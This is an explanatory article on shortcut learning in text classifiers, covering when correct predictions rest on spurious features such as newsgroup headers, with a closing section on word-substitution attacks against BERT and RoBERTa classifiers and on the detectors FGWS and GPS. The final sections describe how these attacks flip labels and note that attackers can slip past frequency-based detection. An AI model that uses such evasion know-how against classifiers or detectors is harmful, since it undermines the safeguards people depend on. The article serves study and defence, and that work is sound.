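# Judging whether a correct text classification rests on sound evidence, and how this differs from detecting attacked or unfamiliar inputs

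## What it means for a correct prediction to be trustworthy

A text classifier is a model that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a product review. Its developers train it on labelled texts (the training data) and then measure its accuracy, which is how often it gives the right label on other labelled texts that they kept aside (the test data). Accuracy is the usual measure of a classifier's quality, but it doesn't show what the classifier relied on in each text. A correct label can rest on something unrelated to the class, so judging whether a correct prediction rests on sound evidence is a separate task. It is easily confused with detecting texts that an attacker has altered and with detecting texts unlike anything in the training data.

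Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the standard example in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME. They trained a classifier to separate posts about "Christianity" from posts about "Atheism" in 20 newsgroups, a widely used collection of online discussion posts. It labelled 94% of the test posts correctly, but the words behind one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either class. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to "Atheism", so the word predicts the label very well within this collection. Researchers call a feature a shortcut, or a spurious feature, when it predicts the label in the available data but is not what the task is about.

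Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters. To test whether its 94% accuracy held elsewhere, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class and ran the classifier on them. It got 57.3% right, where chance would give 50%. They also trained a version on posts with many of the misleading features removed by hand. It scored lower on the newsgroup test posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

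### Confidence and word attributions

Most classifiers give a label, along with a probability for each class. The probability of the predicted class is the classifier's confidence. Neither the label nor the confidence shows which words produced it.

A word attribution gives each word a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the prediction. LIME computes these scores without access to the classifier's internals. It makes thousands of copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each one. It then fits a simple additive model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily and keeping only a handful of words. The model's weights for those words are the scores.

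*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a different classifier on the same newsgroup task, with 92.4% test accuracy. The classifier gave one post a probability of 0.58 for "Atheism", and LIME gave the header word "Posting" a score of 0.15. Without that word, the probability should fall to about 0.43, which would flip the label because the classifier chooses between only two religion sections. The subtraction is approximate because LIME estimates the score from many deletions at once.

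### Four questions about one prediction

Suppose a classifier labels an atheist's post from the test data "Atheism", mainly because the post contains the word "Posting". A reviewer of that prediction might want to know any of four things.

| Question | What it is about | What is needed to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the label correct? | The output | The true label of the text |
| Does the label rest on sound evidence? | The reasoning | An account of what the classifier used, and a standard for what bears on the class |
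| Did someone tamper with the text? | The input | The original text, or traces that the alteration left |
| Is the text unlike the training data? | The input | The training data, and a stated limit to what counts as the same kind of text |

The label for this post is correct, nobody has tampered with anything, and the text comes from the same collection as the training data. The only fault is that the label rests on unsound evidence. A detector of attacks or unfamiliar texts would therefore be working correctly if it let the post through.

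*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of an adversarial example in which an attacker makes minimal changes to a text *x* to produce a text *x′* that stays close to it in meaning but gets a different label from the classifier *f*, so that *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*). A detector then sorts texts into adversarial and clean. If the original label was correct and the meaning has survived, a successful attack must produce a wrong label. Researchers have posed the question about evidence only for correct predictions, so the two tasks start from nearly separate sets of cases. A failed attack leaves an altered text with its correct label, but that text is not an adversarial example under this definition.

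The definition is looser for unfamiliar texts. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), out-of-distribution detection means finding test samples that come from a different distribution than the training data, and what counts as a different distribution depends on the application. For a classifier of film reviews, a legal contract would clearly qualify, while a review of a stage play might or might not.

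*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from wrongly labelled ones, though engineers often treat one as a stand-in for the other. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct. This set changes whenever the model does, whereas whether an input is out-of-distribution depends only on the task and the training data. A model can therefore label an unfamiliar input correctly or a familiar one wrongly. The paper studies images, but its definitions also apply to text. They consider only the input and whether the output is correct, not the evidence behind the output. A correct label that rests on "Posting" is therefore within the model's scope, and a monitor that was perfect by the paper's standard would accept it.

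### Trustworthiness as distinct from trust

The software-testing papers that do take up the question of evidence borrow their central term from Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, a group of philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists. On their definition, a system is trustworthy to a particular person in a particular context if and only if two conditions hold:

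- (a) the system works properly in that context, and
- (b) the person would be justified in believing (a), if he or she came to believe it.

Kästner and colleagues deliberately leave "works properly" vague. They argue that a hiring system has to be fair to work properly, even if nobody wrote fairness into its requirements. Condition (b) makes trustworthiness relative to a person, because justification here depends on the reasons that person has access to. A new system for detecting cancer may be trustworthy to the engineer who built it and understands it in detail, but not to an oncologist who has no insight into how it works.

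Trust, unlike trustworthiness, is an attitude that a person has towards a system. Kästner and colleagues give two examples of a mismatch between them. A judge may put great trust in a system for assessing defendants that is in fact racist, and an elderly driver may distrust a navigation system that works very reliably. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier measured misplaced trust in a small study of an image classifier. They deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies on 20 pictures in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, three still did, although the classifier had not changed.

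The newsgroup classifier shows why the definition has to mention a context. The classifier works on more posts from the same archive, headers included, if working means giving the right label. It does not work on web pages, so condition (a) fails there regardless of what anyone believes. Condition (b) depends on what a person knows about the classifier. Someone who knew only the 94% figure might well be justified in expecting good results on web pages, but not if they had also seen "Posting" and "Host" at the top of the attributions.

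Policy documents use "trustworthy" much more broadly. In Kara's summary, the term describes AI that is lawful, ethical and technically robust, and that follows principles such as safety, privacy, fairness and accountability.

### The definition for a single prediction

Kästner and colleagues define trustworthiness for whole systems. *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues, 2024) shortens their definition to say that a system is trustworthy if it is "right for the right reasons". This changes the meaning of "reasons" from a person's reasons for believing that the system works, as in condition (b), to the classifier's grounds for its label. The two are connected because learning the classifier's grounds can weaken a person's reasons for trusting it. Once someone has seen "Posting" in the attributions and knows that a label rests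 on a quirk of the archive, the label's correctness gives them little reason to expect the next one to be correct.

Tung, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, apply the idea to single predictions. They call a prediction trustworthy when it is correct and the reasoning behind it is plausible, meaning that it agrees with how a person would reason. To make this testable, they require the words that contributed most to the prediction to be semantically related to the predicted class. Relatedness is broader than similarity of meaning. "Desk" and "chair" are related without being similar, and so are "penguin" and "Antarctica". Relatedness also depends on context, since "bank" is related to economics in a sentence about small firms but not in one about a river.

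Given a prediction and its attributions, the label may be wrong, correct because of related words, or correct because of unrelated words. Tung and colleagues study only how to tell the last two cases apart, reasoning that when a label is wrong, the error itself is more important to investigate. Cho and colleagues also exclude wrong labels, because a wrong prediction already fails the definition and a program can filter it out automatically when the test data is labelled.

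Restricting the definition to correct predictions means that applying it requires the true label, which is usually known in testing but rarely once a classifier is in use. Tung and colleagues also propose running their check on live systems, where it can test whether the evidence is related to the predicted class but not whether the prediction is correct. For example, a classifier that labels "not good at all" as positive because of the word "good" has relied on a word closely related to the positive class, so a check of relatedness alone would accept the wrong prediction.

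An earlier standard, from Ribeiro and colleagues, tests whether a prediction depends on untrustworthy features. In a simulation on product reviews, they marked a random quarter of the features as ones that a user would not want to rely on, and called a prediction untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those features from the text. A prediction that gives most of its weight to header words, but would keep its label without them, passes this test and fails the one from Tung and colleagues. The better choice of test seems to depend on the use. Dependence is more relevant for predicting whether the label will stay the same in a setting without headers. If the aim is to find out what the classifier has learned, the weight on header words matters even where it did not decide the label.

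In either case, trustworthiness is a property of a single prediction. Tung and colleagues call this local trustworthiness and distinguish it from global trustworthiness, a model's ability to make trustworthy predictions across a broad range of inputs. They point out that a model isn't necessarily trustworthy even if most of the predictions someone has inspected are.

High confidence is only weak evidence that a correct prediction is trustworthy, so it is a poor substitute for attributions. Tung and colleagues assembled roughly 8,000 correct predictions with trustworthiness labels derived from human judgements. Among predictions with a confidence of 0.8 or more, between 2% and 29% were untrustworthy, depending on the dataset. Among those with lower confidence, between 51% and 92% were trustworthy. The newsgroup data show why a classifier can be confident in an untrustworthy prediction. A word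 with 99% of its occurrences in one class gives the classifier strong statistical grounds for confidence, whether or not the word is sound evidence for that class.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

All of this depends on the attributions describing the classifier accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. It can have either property without the other. For example, some systems have an extra component that learns from human-written explanations to write a justification for each prediction. These justifications will sound reasonable but may not describe what the model did. For Jacovi and Goldberg, the worst case may be a judge who reads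 a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's real reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also argue that a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct labels, even though every explanation would be unfaithful.

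Cho and colleagues use the plausibility of an explanation as a proxy for the trustworthiness of the prediction, and they assume that the explanation is faithful. If it is, an implausible list of words reveals an untrustworthy prediction. With an unfaithful explanation, the check may accept a label that rested on "Posting" because the explanation lists "atheist" and "belief", or reject a sound prediction because the explanation lists words the classifier hardly used. It is hard to establish how often explanations are faithful, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers test for faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

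Plausibility also has a weakness as a standard of evidence, even when the explanation is perfectly faithful, because it measures agreement with human expectation. A word can be relevant to a class in a way that few readers would think of, and a correct prediction that rests on such a word is untrustworthy under a definition based on plausibility.

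## How a classifier learns to be right for the wrong reasons

The newsgroup classifier learned to rely on "Posting" through ordinary training, not because of a programming error. Ordinary training produces this kind of reliance whenever the collected texts contain a feature that happens to correlate with the label, and ordinary testing doesn't reveal it.

The feature first has to occur together with a label, which can happen because of who wrote the texts, which texts were collected, or what instructions the writers received. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, mention search engines that return positive reviews for famous films. In a collection gathered that way, the word "Titanic" would appear mostly in positive reviews, although the title expresses no opinion. Tung and colleagues describe a mental-health classifier for social media posts.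 It did well on its test data but might have relied on post tags and job positions, which were frequent in its training data.

Training then uses any feature that predicts the label. It adjusts the numbers in a classifier *f* to minimise the average loss over the *N* training texts, (1/*N*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*), where *yᵢ* is the correct label of text *xᵢ* and the loss ℓ is large when the classifier gives that label a low probability. The formula contains no term for why a feature predicts the label. If extra weight on "Posting" lowers the average loss, training adds the weight, just as it would for "atheist". The few posts in which "Posting" predicts the wrong label have little effect on the average.

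The test data usually come from the same collection as the training data, so they contain the same feature alongside the same label. A classifier that relies on headers and one that relies on what people write about religion could both reach 94% on such a test. Ribeiro and colleagues had to collect web pages from elsewhere to measure how much the headers mattered.

### The formal definition and what it leaves open

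Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give a formal definition of a shortcut. A feature *a* is spuriously correlated with a label *y* if

*P*(*y* | *a*) ≠ *P*(*y*),

which means that the label is more common, or less common, among texts with the feature than among all texts. If half of the newsgroup posts belonged to "Atheism", *P*(*y*) would be 0.5, while *P*(*y* | *a*) for "Posting" would be 0.99.

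Legitimate evidence also satisfies this inequality. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, and a word with no such relation to the label would be useless as evidence on its own. The definition only compares frequencies within a dataset, so it can't distinguish "amazing" from "Posting". Calling either word a shortcut takes a further judgement about what the task requires.

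In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues avoid this judgement by treating both words as shortcuts. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label, so *p*(*y* | *xᵢ*) is the same for every label *y*, whichever feature *xᵢ* is present. They argue that complex language understanding is such a task. "Amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would judge a review by how its words combine rather than by that word alone.

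Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on what the classifier is for. Relying on "amazing" is useful for sorting film reviews accurately, but misleading for testing whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. Someone reviewing single predictions usually has an aim closer to accurate sorting. Under Tung and colleagues' definition, a correct "positive" that rests on "amazing" is trustworthy, though the same word counts as an artifact in a competency problem.

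### A statistical test for suspicious words

The competency assumption leads to a simple test. Let *n* be the number of times a word occurs in the dataset, *p̂* the share of those occurrences that carry a given label, and *p*₀ the share expected if the word were uninformative. The test statistic is

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*).

Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels, so that *p*₀ = 1/3, and a word occurs in 1,000 texts, 45% of which have the same label. The numerator is about 0.117 and the standard error in the denominator is √(0.222/1,000), or about 0.0149, so *z* is about 7.8. If the word occurred in only 100 texts with the same 45% share, *z* would be about 2.5.

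Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. In this task, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and testing them all at the usual thresholds would produce many false positives. They therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, which raises the threshold to a *z* of roughly 5. The word in the example passes this threshold with 1,000 occurrences but not with 100.

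Earlier studies ranked words by how strongly they are associated with a label, using an arbitrary cutoff to exclude rare words. That approach finds extreme cases such as "nobody", which almost always appears with the contradiction label in SNLI. The *z*-test also finds very frequent words that are only slightly associated with a label. The words "for" and "to" have the highest scores for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

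To test whether trained models had picked up these weaker correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave them single-word inputs. They compared 50 high-scoring words with 50 low-scoring ones for each label. On average, a model trained on SNLI gave the associated label a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for high-scoring words than for low-scoring ones when the label was entailment, 12.5 points higher for contradiction and 7.9 points higher for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. Single-word inputs are very unnatural, and Gardner and colleagues caution that a model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

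### Why larger datasets expose more such words

Collecting more data in the same way does not help, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of biased collection to explain why. Imagine a person drawing texts with two possible labels from an unbiased pool. Whenever the word "amazing" turns up in a negative text, the person discards the text with probability *r* and draws again. Of the texts with "amazing", all the positive ones survive and a fraction 1 − *r* of the negative ones do. The positive share is then

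1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

With no bias, the share is 0.5. With *r* = 0.1, it is about 0.526, however many texts the person collects, but the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. For this word, *z* is about 0.5 after 100 occurrences and about 5.3 after 10,000. The bias is significant only in the larger dataset, although it is no stronger there. Gardner and colleagues found this pattern in SNLI, where a random 24% of the training data contained far fewer significant words than the full training set.

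Nobody discards texts this way, and Gardner and colleagues offer the model only as an approximation of the outcome. The model also doesn't measure how much harm a slight correlation does. A *z* of 5.3 means the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a classifier that relied on this word alone would be right only 52.6% of the time.

### Objections to treating every correlation as an artifact

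Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" and supposes that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. Gardner and colleagues would treat the two correlations alike. Eisenstein points out that changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. It is also much easier to imagine a group of reviewers who dislike pizza than one that uses "amazing" as an insult. The correlation with "pizza" is therefore more likely to fail on new data.

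He then uses a miniature grammar that generates reviews to show how rarely real text could meet the competency assumption. Each review has a subject (pizza or sushi), a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. "Pizza" is uninformative only if reviewers like both foods equally, and "wasn't" only if positive and negative reviews use negation equally often. For the adjectives to be uninformative too, half of all reviews would have to be negated, with "wasn't disappointing" as common as "was great". Each further rule in the grammar adds such conditions, so nearly every word in a realistic dataset will correlate with some label.

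The balanced case also shows that the test can miss words that affect the sentiment. When exactly half of the reviews contain a negation, neither "wasn't" nor "great" correlates with the label, yet changing either one would reverse the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be spurious in the causal sense, and that only knowledge of the task can show which correlated features are spurious. The *z*-test seems most useful for finding candidates, which a person then has to sort.

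Joshi, Pan and He suggest sorting features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the true label would change if another word that fits the context replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. "Titanic" scores low on both in film reviews, so a classifier should ignore it. In natural language inference, "not" often has a high probability of necessity, because without it the two sentences may no longer contradict each other. Even an ideal reader therefore has to use it, although it doesn't produce a contradiction by itself.

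By this account, many of the features that researchers have labelled spurious are more like "not" than like "Titanic", and relying on them is a fault only when the classifier ignores the rest of the sentence. This makes a single prediction harder to judge. If "not" has the highest attribution score for a correct prediction of "contradiction", the scores look much the same whether the classifier used what the word negates or predicts "contradiction" whenever a negation appears.

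### Hypothesis-only classifiers

Natural language inference is the best-studied case because it allows a direct check. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that sees only one of them should do no better than chance. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, the hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against a baseline of about 35%.

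The clues came from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers had to write one hypothesis per label for each premise, and they found quick ways to do it. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, the entailed hypothesis was that there were at least three people on the dock. The neutral one added a purpose, that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction added "not". Across SNLI, generic words such as "outdoors" and "animal" were associated with entailment, and "nobody" and "no" with contradiction. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral. Gururangan and colleagues traced some of these habits to the instructions, whose single example replaced "dogs" with "animals" and added the phrase "to catch a stick" to make a neutral sentence.

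The problem extends beyond SNLI. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that hypothesis-only classifiers did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation is correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced text but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions, so the correlation would no longer help a classifier outside the benchmark.

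A classifier given both sentences may not use a clue just because it exists in the data. Gururangan and colleagues tested this indirectly by dividing each test set into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had mislabelled. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On the first MultiNLI test set, the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. Models that rely on the clues would be expected to show such a gap, though the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

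*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that newer models such as BERT, a language model that developers train further for particular tasks, fell to about 35% accuracy on MultiNLI when given no premises, about the same as always choosing the most common label. This is only weak evidence that the models ignore cues such as "nobody", because a missing premise is itself a strange input, and a model could answer poorly without one yet still rely on the word when both sentences are present. Ravuru and Srivastava also distinguish a pattern in the data from a model's use of it. The odds of contradiction in MultiNLI are 2.86 times as high for pairs with "never", but showing whether a given model uses the word requires editing the text.

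Removing the clues afterwards is also difficult. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain in neutral and entailed pairs and become a clue to those labels instead.

### HANS, a test on which the shortcut fails

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built test sentences on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. The shortcut is to predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. MultiNLI's training data encourages this, since the shortcut works in 2,158 examples and fails in only 261. In 133 of those 261, only the premise contains a negation, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut about negation and keep the first.

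Their test set, HANS, covers this rule and two narrower versions of it. For each of the three, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in total. They used plain vocabulary, and every verb had appeared at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data in each construction where they used it. A model that follows the rules will answer "entailment" every time, so it should score near 100% on the half of HANS where the rules are right and near zero on the other.

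BERT, after training on MultiNLI, scored 84% on that dataset's own test set. Its results on HANS were as follows.

| Rule | A pair on which it fails | Accuracy where the rule works | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis built from the premise's words follows | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken run of the premise's words follows | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
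| Any complete clause or phrase in the premise follows | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, where guessing between the two answers would give 50%, and three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%. The crowd workers were about as accurate where the answer was entailment (75%) as where it was not (77%), so they were probably not following the rules.

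Joshi, Pan and He warn against using these scores to judge the size of the problem. They compared HANS with pairs from MultiNLI in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. On the pairs without entailment, a BERT model scored 12.9% in HANS and 82.5% in MultiNLI. RoBERTa-large, a stronger model of the same type, scored 56.2% and 93.6%. HANS requires models to handle passives and words such as "probably", which are rare in MultiNLI, so some of the failures may come from unfamiliar grammar. But unfamiliar grammar alone would not explain why the errors go so consistently towards "entailment". A plausible explanation for both results is that the models fall back on word overlap when they can't interpret the sentence.

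McCoy and colleagues also retrained BERT with 30,000 extra examples built like those in HANS, an addition of about 8% to the original training data. BERT then scored 100% in every category. But when they left entailed passives out of the extra examples and kept the non-entailed ones, BERT got every entailed passive wrong. It had apparently learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means no entailment.

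### Large language models as classifiers

Developers can use a large language model to classify texts without training it on the task's dataset. They give it an instruction and the text, and it returns a label. A model that has never trained on SNLI can't have learned from it that "nobody" signals contradiction. But its earlier training still contains correlations, which are harder to list because that training covers a vast amount of text and many tasks.

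In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a shortcut based on how an instruction is phrased. They call a sequence of parts of speech a syntactic template. For example, "Where is Paris located?" followed by the answer "France" has the template adverb, verb, name, verb, name. If most training questions about countries follow one template, a model may associate the template itself with country names. Some models answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same template.

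To test this under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an openly available model, on 21,606 factual statements, with a separate template for each kind of fact. The largest version completed 94% of the statements correctly with the familiar template and 40% when the template came from a different kind of fact. The smallest fell from 93% to 42%, so using a larger model did not prevent the drop.

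That experiment planted the correlation on purpose and tested factual recall. To test ready-made models, Shaib and colleagues took classification tasks from FlanV2, a collection that phrases many tasks as instructions, and swapped in templates from other tasks. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 fell from 0.85 to 0.48, even though the wording within each template changed only by synonyms. On e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, it fell from 0.61 to 0.46. Llama-4-Maverick, a larger model from Meta, fell only from 0.84 to 0.81 on e-SNLI. Its accuracy on Sentiment140 did not drop, but it was only 0.33 to begin with, so that result is hard to interpret.

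An instruction written for another task may also be less clear, so the drop after swapping templates shows that phrasing matters but only suggests that the cause is an association between template and subject. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison for content words. It planted actors' names in film reviews so that a name predicted the label, and confirmed that the model used the names. Switching off particular attention heads, the components that pass information between words, reduced this effect and had little impact on the rest of the classification.

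The hypothesis-only check gave a more favourable result on *SEA-NLI* (2026), a new inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. Google's Gemma-3, with 27 billion parameters, was tested using the F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. It scored between 77 and 87 with both sentences and between 21 and 28 with the hypothesis alone, below the 33 expected from random guessing. This shows that the model needed the premise. It is weaker evidence for the study's conclusion that the dataset is free of clues, because Gemma-3 appears not to have been trained on it. Gururangan and colleagues trained their classifier on the hypotheses, so it had a chance to learn any patterns in them.

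Prompting has not replaced training, and classifiers trained on SNLI can still learn the old clues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model was most confident about contradictions, and the strongest features it used to predict them were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never", much as in 2018.

Developers also use language models to write training data, but this data can contain the same kinds of clues as sentences written by hurried crowd workers. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) tests this with hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI. Two such classifiers scored 64% and 72% on SNLI's own hypotheses, and 82% and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, so clues learned from the crowd workers' sentences worked even better on the machine-written ones. The model-written datasets also had clues of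 their own, such as a capitalised "There", which indicated entailment in those datasets but not in SNLI.

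## How attacked inputs are detected

The shortcuts described so far come from the training data and affect texts that nobody has altered. A word-substitution attack happens after training. The attacker takes a text that the classifier labels correctly and replaces some words with near-synonyms until the label changes, while trying to preserve the meaning for a human reader. A detector has to recognise the altered text without seeing the original.

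*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that labelled the phrase "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. After an attack replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", it labelled the phrase negative with 56.3% confidence.

Attacks of this kind are automated searches. A typical one deletes each word in turn to see how much the classifier's output depends on it, then tries replacements for the most important words until the label changes. Attacks differ in how similar the altered text must be to the original. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often four attacks succeeded against BERT classifiers of film reviews (the IMDB dataset) and news items (AG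 News).

| Attack | Source of replacement words | Success on IMDB | Success on AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words with similar numerical representations | 99% | 81% |
| PWWS | A dictionary of synonyms | 97% | 57% |
| BAE | BERT's guesses for the gap | 64% | 14% |
| TF-adj | As TextFooler, with stricter similarity limits | 11% | 5% |

TextFooler tried an average of 558 versions of each film review. It succeeded nine times as often on those reviews as TF-adj, which has stricter limits, so much of its success depends on substitutions that those limits would rule out. PWWS replaced "sweet" with "odoriferous", which few readers would accept as a synonym in a film review. Attacks therefore preserve meaning only approximately, and awkward substitutions like this one make them easier to detect.

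### Frequency-guided word substitution

FGWS, a detector from Mozes and colleagues, relies on word frequency because attacks tend to replace words with rarer ones. In PWWS attacks on a RoBERTa classifier of IMDB film reviews, a typical removed word had occurred about 1,000 times in the training data and a typical inserted word about 80 times (converted from average log frequencies). The other three attacks in their study showed the same tendency.

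FGWS tries to reverse the substitutions. Given a text *X* that the classifier has labelled *y*, it works as follows:

1. Select every word that is rarer in the training data than a limit δ.
2. Find words of similar meaning for each selected word, and swap in the most common of them if it is more common than the word in the text.
3. Run the classifier on the new text *X′* and raise the alarm if *f*(*X*)ᵧ − *f*(*X′*)ᵧ > γ, where *f*(*X*)ᵧ is the probability that the classifier gives to label *y*.

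For the romantic comedy, FGWS happened to restore both original words, and the probability of "negative" fell from 56.3% to about 0.1%.

Mozes and colleagues set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of the untouched texts in a validation set held out for tuning. They chose δ by testing values on texts altered by one of their simpler attacks, so FGWS needs some attacked texts for tuning even though it has no detector to train. On IMDB reviews, it caught 76.4% of the successful PWWS attacks and wrongly flagged 9.3% of untouched texts. On SST-2, which has much shorter film-review texts, it caught 65.6% and wrongly flagged 11.4%.

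FGWS assumes that attackers insert words rarer than the ones they remove, and that a more common word of similar meaning will reverse the attack's effect. In one review of a horror film, an attack changed the label from negative to positive by replacing "old" with "ancient". "Ancient" is less common than "old", but FGWS left it in place and missed the attack.

Yoo and colleagues found a larger weakness when they tested FGWS on attacks that choose less conspicuous words. They measured its AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random attacked text a higher score than a random untouched one (50% would be guessing). For BERT on IMDB, the AUC was 90.8% against PWWS attacks but only 70.9% against BAE attacks. An attacker could also deliberately avoid rare words. Mozes and colleagues restricted attacks to equally common replacements, which made the attacks much less effective because there were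 fewer words to choose from. They did not determine whether FGWS would detect the attacks that still succeeded.

### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

Later detectors look for instability instead of rare words. The idea is that a successful attack leaves the text close to the point where the label changes, so small further changes have unusually large effects. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity* (GPS; Tuck and Verma, 2025) looks for this instability inside the classifier. Before a model such as RoBERTa assigns a label, it converts the text into lists of numbers, which can be averaged into a single list called an embedding. GPS hides words one at a time and measures how far the embedding moves.

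The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the embedding **e** of the whole text by averaging the model's final internal representations of its words and word pieces.
2. Score the importance of each word by its gradient, which measures how strongly a tiny change to the word's numerical representation would affect the loss for the predicted label. For word *k*, the score is αₖ = Σ ‖∇ℓ‖, summed over the pieces into which the model splits the word. Keep the 20 words with the highest scores.
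3. Replace each of these words in turn with a mask, a symbol that stands for a hidden word, and compute the new embedding **e**ₖ. The sensitivity of the word is *s*ₖ = 1 − cos(**e**, **e**ₖ), which is zero if the embedding keeps its direction and grows as the direction changes.
4. Arrange the sensitivities and importance scores in the order of the words in the text, with zeros for words outside the top 20. A small neural network reads the two sequences and labels the text attacked or untouched.

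The network in the last step learns its decision rule from labelled examples of both kinds, so nobody has to set a threshold by hand. Tuck and Verma illustrate the measurement with the sentence "The film was severely awful", in which an attack replaces "awful" with "terrible". Hiding "terrible" in the altered sentence gives a sensitivity of 0.028, while hiding "awful" in the original gives 0.014. The values for "film" and "severely" are 0.010 and 0.012.

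GPS was tested on film reviews, restaurant reviews and news items, with two classifiers and three attacks: TextFooler, BERT-Attack (which chooses replacements that fit the context) and DeepWordBug (which misspells words). Across the 18 combinations of text type, classifier and attack, the average sensitivity was 0.014 for untouched texts and 0.028 for attacked ones.

Tuck and Verma describe this doubling as a sign that altered words are disproportionately sensitive. But when they hid 20 random words instead of the 20 most important ones, the averages were 0.013 and 0.026, almost the same ratio. This result fits better with attacked texts being less stable as a whole, though it isn't conclusive, because 20 random words from a short news item will often include some of the altered ones.

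The choice of words mattered for detection. The version that used gradients was more accurate than the random version in all 18 combinations. Some of this advantage may come from the importance scores themselves, because the network received real scores in the gradient version but a score of 1 for every selected word in the random version.

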